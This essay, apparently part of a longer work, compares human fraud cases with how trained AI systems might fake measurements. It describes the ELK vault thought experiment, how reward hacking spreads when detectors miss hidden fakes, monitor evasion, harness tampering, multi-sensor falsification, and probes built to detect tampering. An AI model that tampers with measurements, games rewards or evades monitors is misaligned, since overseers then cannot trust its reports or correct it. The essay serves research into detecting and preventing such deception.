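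A critic can answer that people make such claims only after the fraud is exposed, when they have lost savings or their car has lost value. Someone who says in 2009 that Madoff was already wronging her in 2006 knows how the story ended. She may be objecting to the later loss and dating it to when its cause began. On this view, she always wanted a comfortable retirement, and real shares mattered to her only as a means to it.

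The critic can explain why even the client who got all her money out in time objected. She had run a serious risk of losing it, and people reasonably object to risks that come to nothing. On this view, she minded the chance of a loss that she would have noticed.

Even if all of this is right, the client in 2006 had a reason to prefer real shares to a convincing statement, because real shares would still have been there when everyone asked for their money at once. She therefore also had a reason to want somebody to call the custodian, although nothing she had seen could tell her whether the shares were real. So the critic may be right about why people value the underlying state, but it doesn't follow that a good reading is all they want.

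The client's distress is about something that was already true before she heard the news, so it also seems odd to place the whole harm in the discovery. If she had lost nothing until then, she should blame Madoff for confessing, and Kotz should have counted it in the SEC's favor that it missed the fraud for 16 years. The critic can answer part of this, because an earlier exposure would have saved later investors.

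A harder test would involve someone who lost nothing and ran no risk. Suppose the client had been guaranteed in 2006 that every withdrawal would arrive, that no other investor would suffer and that nobody would ever find out. If she would still pay a dollar to have real shares, she values something besides the consequences that anyone could notice.

The documented cases cannot show whether people would pay that dollar. Madoff's clients who had withdrawn more than they paid in come closest, but the trustee sued many of them, which gave them a financial grievance as well. Every other case also ended with somebody noticing a consequence. Researchers could ask people to choose between imagined cases, but someone who says she would pay for the real shares may not believe the guarantee.

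## How faking by a trained AI system would differ

The contractor who wedged the float knew that the tank was empty, so the hospital could have found out by getting him to talk. A trained AI system that tampers with a measurement may also contain information about what really happened, but people might not know how to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained this problem with an imaginary vault.

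### The vault and the camera

The vault protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The owner watches through a camera. The system chooses its actions in three steps:

1. *Predict.* A trained model, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
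2. *Judge.* People rate the predicted footage, or another model imitates their ratings.
3. *Act.* A search program tries many sequences, and the vault carries out the one with the best rating.

One sequence of actions might stop a thief from stealing a diamond, while another might let him put a photograph of it in front of the camera and leave with the real one. Both produce the same footage and get the same rating. A commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the work, argued that a search for highly rated sequences may end up preferring the photograph, because controlling what a camera shows is easier than controlling everything else.

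Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat them all. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that runs his vault.

They look inside the predictor instead. It can correctly predict a picture of a diamond after the theft only if its calculations somehow take the photograph into account. They use the term *latent knowledge* for information that a model uses but does not output. They propose training an extra part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

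### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's model of events. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the footage.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
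|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters give different answers only in the photograph case, and people fooled by the photograph cannot provide the right answer for training. If they mistakenly label such a case "yes", the human simulator scores higher than the reporter that answers correctly.

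Christiano and colleagues tried many remedies and found a possible failure in each. For example, a person could tamper with the camera and supply the true answers, which would catch a reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that imitated a viewer who checked for every trick a person might think of would still pass, and would then fail on a trick that no person would think of. Another proposal, from outside ARC's original report, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* argues that a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

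These arguments concern a hypothetical system. Researchers using this method reject a remedy if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so such a case does not show that the remedy would usually fail. Christiano put the chance that a solution is possible even for the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

### Fakes that nobody planned

Volkswagen's engineers planned their cheat, but no one planned the robot hand's fake grasp, which came from training, or the digital organisms' pause during tests, which evolved. These experiments show that faking can arise without a plan, whereas the vault is only a thought experiment.

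An investigator looking for a motive or a secret meeting would find nothing in such a case. Research on lie detection has a similar difficulty, because most definitions of deception require an intention to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception by language models, avoids the problem by defining its training examples without referring to intent.

The difference between AI systems and people is smaller than it first seems. A ministry that promotes managers who meet the plan will also promote managers who successfully lie about meeting it, even if nobody at the ministry wants liars. And some AI systems now write out a plan to cheat, as o3 did in METR's tests.

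*Breaking Bad* (2026) reports another similarity. Its researchers started from evidence that people tend to cheat when they miss their goals, and looked for something similar in language models. Without using any examples of reward hacking, they identified a pattern of activity inside the models that corresponds to a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger as failed attempts accumulated, and after altering it directly, the researchers concluded that it caused reward hacking. Training could therefore plausibly produce a general tendency to cheat under difficulty, with the model working out the details of each fake itself. However, the experiment doesn't show where the tendency came from.

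### Punishing only the fakes that are caught

Developers can add a detector to training so that cheating gets a low reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), an AI judge rates each response for reward hacking from 0 (a straightforward attempt at the task) to 10. This discourages cheating that the judge detects, but cheating it misses still gets a high reward.

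In a simplified example, a system makes honest attempts 90 percent of the time, obvious fakes 9 percent and hidden fakes 1 percent. The task is hard, so only one honest attempt in five succeeds and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The detector catches every obvious fake, which scores 0, but misses every hidden fake, which scores 1. After each round, training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its average score.

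| After round | Honest attempts | Obvious fakes | Hidden fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 3 | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| 4 | 13% | 0% | 87% |

A developer who counted only detected fakes would see cheating fall from 9 percent to zero and stay there.

The hidden fakes spread because the honest task is hard. If honest attempts always succeeded, hidden fakes would stay at about 1 percent. They would also stop spreading if surprise checks through another channel caught four out of five of them, because they would then score no better on average than honest attempts. An imperfect detector can prevent the spread, but only if it catches enough of every kind of fake.

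The evidence from real training is mixed. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that language models trained against detectors that monitor their internal activity could learn to evade some of them but not others.

Fraud enforcement has the same weakness, since it removes only the people who get caught. But a forger whose letter looks wrong may go to prison, while a training run discards the failed attempt and generates another, perhaps thousands of times. Some systems also change their own software and keep the changes in later versions. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that tampering can then accumulate from one version to the next.

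Developers can keep one detector out of training and use it only to measure the result. Training would then put no direct pressure on the system to get past that detector. This protection would weaken if developers kept changing the training until the detector also gave a good result.

### No accomplices, but complete records

Madoff and the Uzbek farms needed accomplices who might have talked, but an AI system could fake a result without involving anyone else.

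People could ask the system, but it might be unable to give a useful answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered 19 language models' answers while the models were writing them. In every model, the probabilities given to the following words showed that the alteration had registered as unexpected. Yet almost none reported tampering, and when a model did mention something odd, it attributed this to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Because the researchers did the tampering, the experiment did not test whether models would report their own. It does show that information can affect a model's output without the model reporting it.

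Overseers of AI systems have other advantages that no fraud investigator has had. The SEC could not start Madoff's career again with a different custodian to see whether he would still cheat, but a developer can run the same model a hundred times and change one detail. Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, draw on long experience with malicious software that behaves well when someone is studying it. They recommend that evaluators:

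- vary the test set-up and report the worst result
- let the system act in a realistic copy of its environment, where its actions have no lasting effects
- treat attempts to probe the environment as a warning sign
- test again at unpredictable times after release

Repeating a run is useful only if something relevant changes. An identical copy of the AI system may repeat the same fake, just as the second computer in an office infected with Fast16 repeated the wrong result.

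Developers can also record every command a system gives. NIST recommends reviewing these records for cheating, with help from AI tools, because new models may find new ways to cheat on old tests. In fraud cases, someone else often held the evidence that the checkers were missing. With an AI system, the developer may already have that evidence, but someone still has to recognise it.

Faked results can be hard to detect even when auditors can see everything. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* gave auditors scientific papers and the code behind them, some of it altered to produce false results. The best AI auditor, which could run experiments on the code, achieved an AUROC of 0.77. This means that, given a randomly chosen sabotaged project and a randomly chosen honest one, it would find the sabotaged one more suspicious 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for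 guessing. When the auditor could propose five repairs to a sabotaged project, the right one was among them only 53 percent of the time.

Overseers can avoid some of this detective work by keeping a check out of the system's reach. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), AI agents improve a program and can also edit the code that scores it. The researchers recalculate the score with an untouched copy of the scoring code stored elsewhere. If an agent has changed its own copy to report 95 percent and the untouched copy gives 70, the researchers can see that the score was faked. This check is like calling Madoff's custodian, except that it can happen automatically after every run.

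These advantages mostly belong to the developer. A customer who receives only the system's answers is closer to the position of Madoff's clients.

### The cost of a consistent false picture

At Natanz, one recording could both mislead the operators and keep the alarms from going off. A more capable AI system might corrupt several unconnected sources, such as the vault's cameras, alarm records and guards' reports. No documented AI case comes close to this, so the concern rests mainly on argument.

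An experiment in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) supports part of this. Researchers planted hidden instructions that made AI systems misbehave only in circumstances that the ordinary tests did not cover. Every system passed checks of its answers on those tests. Outside the tests, more capable models followed the hidden instructions more reliably and did more harm. However, people had planted this behaviour, and the systems did not have to falsify several sources at once.

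However, a false picture becomes harder to maintain as people check more of it. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) explains this with a formal model in which a real change can affect everything that depends on it, while a false reading affects nothing else. If a thief takes the diamond, the weight on the pedestal falls, a light beam no longer reflects off the stone, and a visiting jeweller finds nothing to examine. Faking the picture on one camera hides none of these effects.

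Suppose protecting the diamond takes 12 hours of work and falsifying one reading takes an hour. Faking takes less work than protecting it when there are up to 11 readings, and protecting it takes less when there are more than 12. The false readings also have to agree with one another. *n* readings form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 5 readings form 10 pairs and 20 readings form 190.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) points out that incomplete tampering can also be detectable. Suppose a system tries to falsify three cameras, with an independent 70 percent chance of success on each. It falsifies all three in 34 percent of attempts and none in 3 percent. In the remaining 63 percent, the cameras disagree, so the owner knows that something is wrong. In an ordinary failure to protect the diamond, all three cameras would show an empty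 pedestal.

If the chance of falsifying each camera rose to 99 percent, the cameras would disagree in only 3 percent of attempts. A more capable system would therefore remove much of the evidence that the owner had relied on. Each extra fake could also take less work, because a system that had worked out one coherent false story could use it to generate every reading, as Madoff's staff did with their invented trades.

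Christiano and colleagues make a related argument about the reporter. A dishonest reporter only has to pass the consistency checks that people can apply, so the work it must do depends mostly on how people think. An honest reporter may have to do more work as the predictor becomes more complex. In a complex enough system, lying consistently could therefore be easier than reporting the truth. They call the argument "very far from watertight" and leave open whether some consistency check could make honesty easier.

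### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four sets of examples to test whether a model's internal activity could reveal a fake. In each set, several measurements were meant to show whether a desired outcome had occurred.

| Examples | Desired outcome | Measurements | Detection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short computer programs | A "diamond" is still in a "vault" | Its shine, its hardness and a printed list of the contents | Four methods beat the simple ones |
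| Stories about an AI system | It really makes a target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The best method helped but was far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | The original text met a certain condition | Three features of the rewritten text | The best method helped but was far from perfect |
| Solutions to programming problems | The solution is correct | Its results on several test cases | No method beat the simplest ones |

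The vault here is a list in a computer program, and the diamond is an item on it. One piece of code is meant to protect the diamond and another to steal it. In a typical fake, the stealing code replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and other code makes the shine and the printed list look right.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then wanted to distinguish a *real positive*, where all the measurements were good because the diamond was there, from a *fake positive*, where all were good even though the diamond was gone. They had a *trusted set* of simple programs without tampering, and an *untrusted set* in which they pretended not to know which positives were fake. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs used for training, 40 percent were real positives and 10 percent were fake positives. The measurements disagreed in another 15 percent.

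Their most promising method used those disagreements:

1. Collect the untrusted programs whose measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tampered and partly failed.
2. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish them from trusted programs.
3. Apply the probe to programs whose measurements all look good, and flag those that resemble the failed tampering.

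On the diamond programs, this method reached an AUROC of 0.93 for telling real successes from fake ones, although the probe was trained without any examples labelled as fake.

The method was less successful on the other sets. Disagreement is weaker evidence of tampering among the programming solutions, since an honest mistake can also pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether the poor results came from weak methods or unrealistic examples. They had also written or arranged all the tampering themselves, and no system was trying to get past the probe. Training could make tampering harder for the probe to detect by rewarding systems that leave few signs of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a system to tamper in a safer environment, to give the probe enough examples.

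Researchers have since tried many other ways to recognise unusual activity inside a model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. They thought such detectors might help where mistakes would do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably needed better ones.

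Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, took a different approach because other researchers had shown that a model's activity can look normal while it behaves harmfully. They make many small random changes to the model's internal settings. After each change, they measure how well the model still does on trusted examples and how strongly it still supports the answer under investigation. In simplified form, the score is:

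score = average correlation between changes on the trusted examples and changes on the new one

For example, suppose a model identifies aeroplanes by their wings, but somebody has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard. A change that makes the model worse at recognising wings should weaken its answer for any normal picture of an aeroplane. The same change may not affect its answer for a picture with the checkerboard, in which case the correlation is low and the detector flags that picture.

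Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models with planted behaviour of this sort, even when the model had been trained to disguise its activity. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.93 because the tasks differed. The researchers also had to plant the behaviour, since models that deceive spontaneously are not readily available.

Other recent studies look for reward hacking or falsehoods directly. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested a detector on three families of models trained on varying amounts of reward-hacking examples. The detector's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and 1 is perfect. However, the researchers used another AI model's judgments as the correct answers, so a hack missed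 by both the detector and that model would have counted as a success for the detector.

In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* trained probes on large, openly available models, mostly using statements that the surrounding text showed to be false. The probes also detected falsehoods about the models' own beliefs, which are harder for an outsider to check. This is encouraging for the vault, where people can only supply examples of lies they already know how to recognise. But it shows only that a detector can extend to some new falsehoods, and the lie about the photograph might be different from all of them.

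### Distinctions for which people have no concept

A wedged float, a forged bank letter and cotton in an air sampler each take one sentence to explain. The AI fakes found so far, such as the hand between the camera and the object, also take only one. In each case, people had missed a fact but already had the ideas they needed to understand it.

Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that describes the world differently from people. It might record what is at every point in space and have no separate idea of a diamond. Translation would then be fairly simple, because the reporter could check which points contained the diamond. They worry more about messy differences with no short explanation, since people cannot yet interpret much of what happens inside large language models. ARC says the core difficulty is matching an AI system's model of the world to a human one.

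Sometimes people would be able to understand the result of the faking but not the method. For example, a thief might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no engineer has discovered. The owner could not follow how he did it but would understand that the diamond was gone. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra expected a solution to cover thefts by methods humans can't understand. The reporter would only have to answer an ordinary question about the diamond.

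In a harder case, people would have no word for the difference between a good outcome and a fake one. Suppose an inspector in 1700, who knew nothing of germs, compared two glasses of clear water, one of which carried typhoid. They would look, smell and weigh the same. If an honest expert from the future told him that one contained harmful bacteria, he would not understand her. He would understand if she said that people who drank from it would fall ill, but to explain it that way she would have to know which consequence mattered to him. For a subtler difference, there might be no such simple translation.

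People can learn new concepts, as they later did with germs, and AI systems might help them learn faster. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough. For example, training a system to predict how a protein folds might take far fewer resources than training one that could also explain why. But they also suggest that if people could examine the system's model of the world directly, the right translation might become obvious much sooner than if they had to discover everything from scratch.

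People who cannot describe a difference might still care about it a great deal once somebody explains it, though a critic could reply that they have no reason to mind it until then. The inspector in 1700 certainly preferred water that would not make him ill, even though he lacked the concept needed to describe what made it safe. His position differs from that of a client with guaranteed withdrawals who is asked whether she would pay a dollar to have real shares, because she knows what she would be buying. Someone who lacks the concept cannot say which outcome she prefers until she understands the difference.

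The known human cases offer little guidance on how people would cope with a fake of this kind, because in each of them somebody knew what an independent check should measure. A second inspector with his own equipment would not have helped with the two glasses, because he would have examined the same properties and found the same result.
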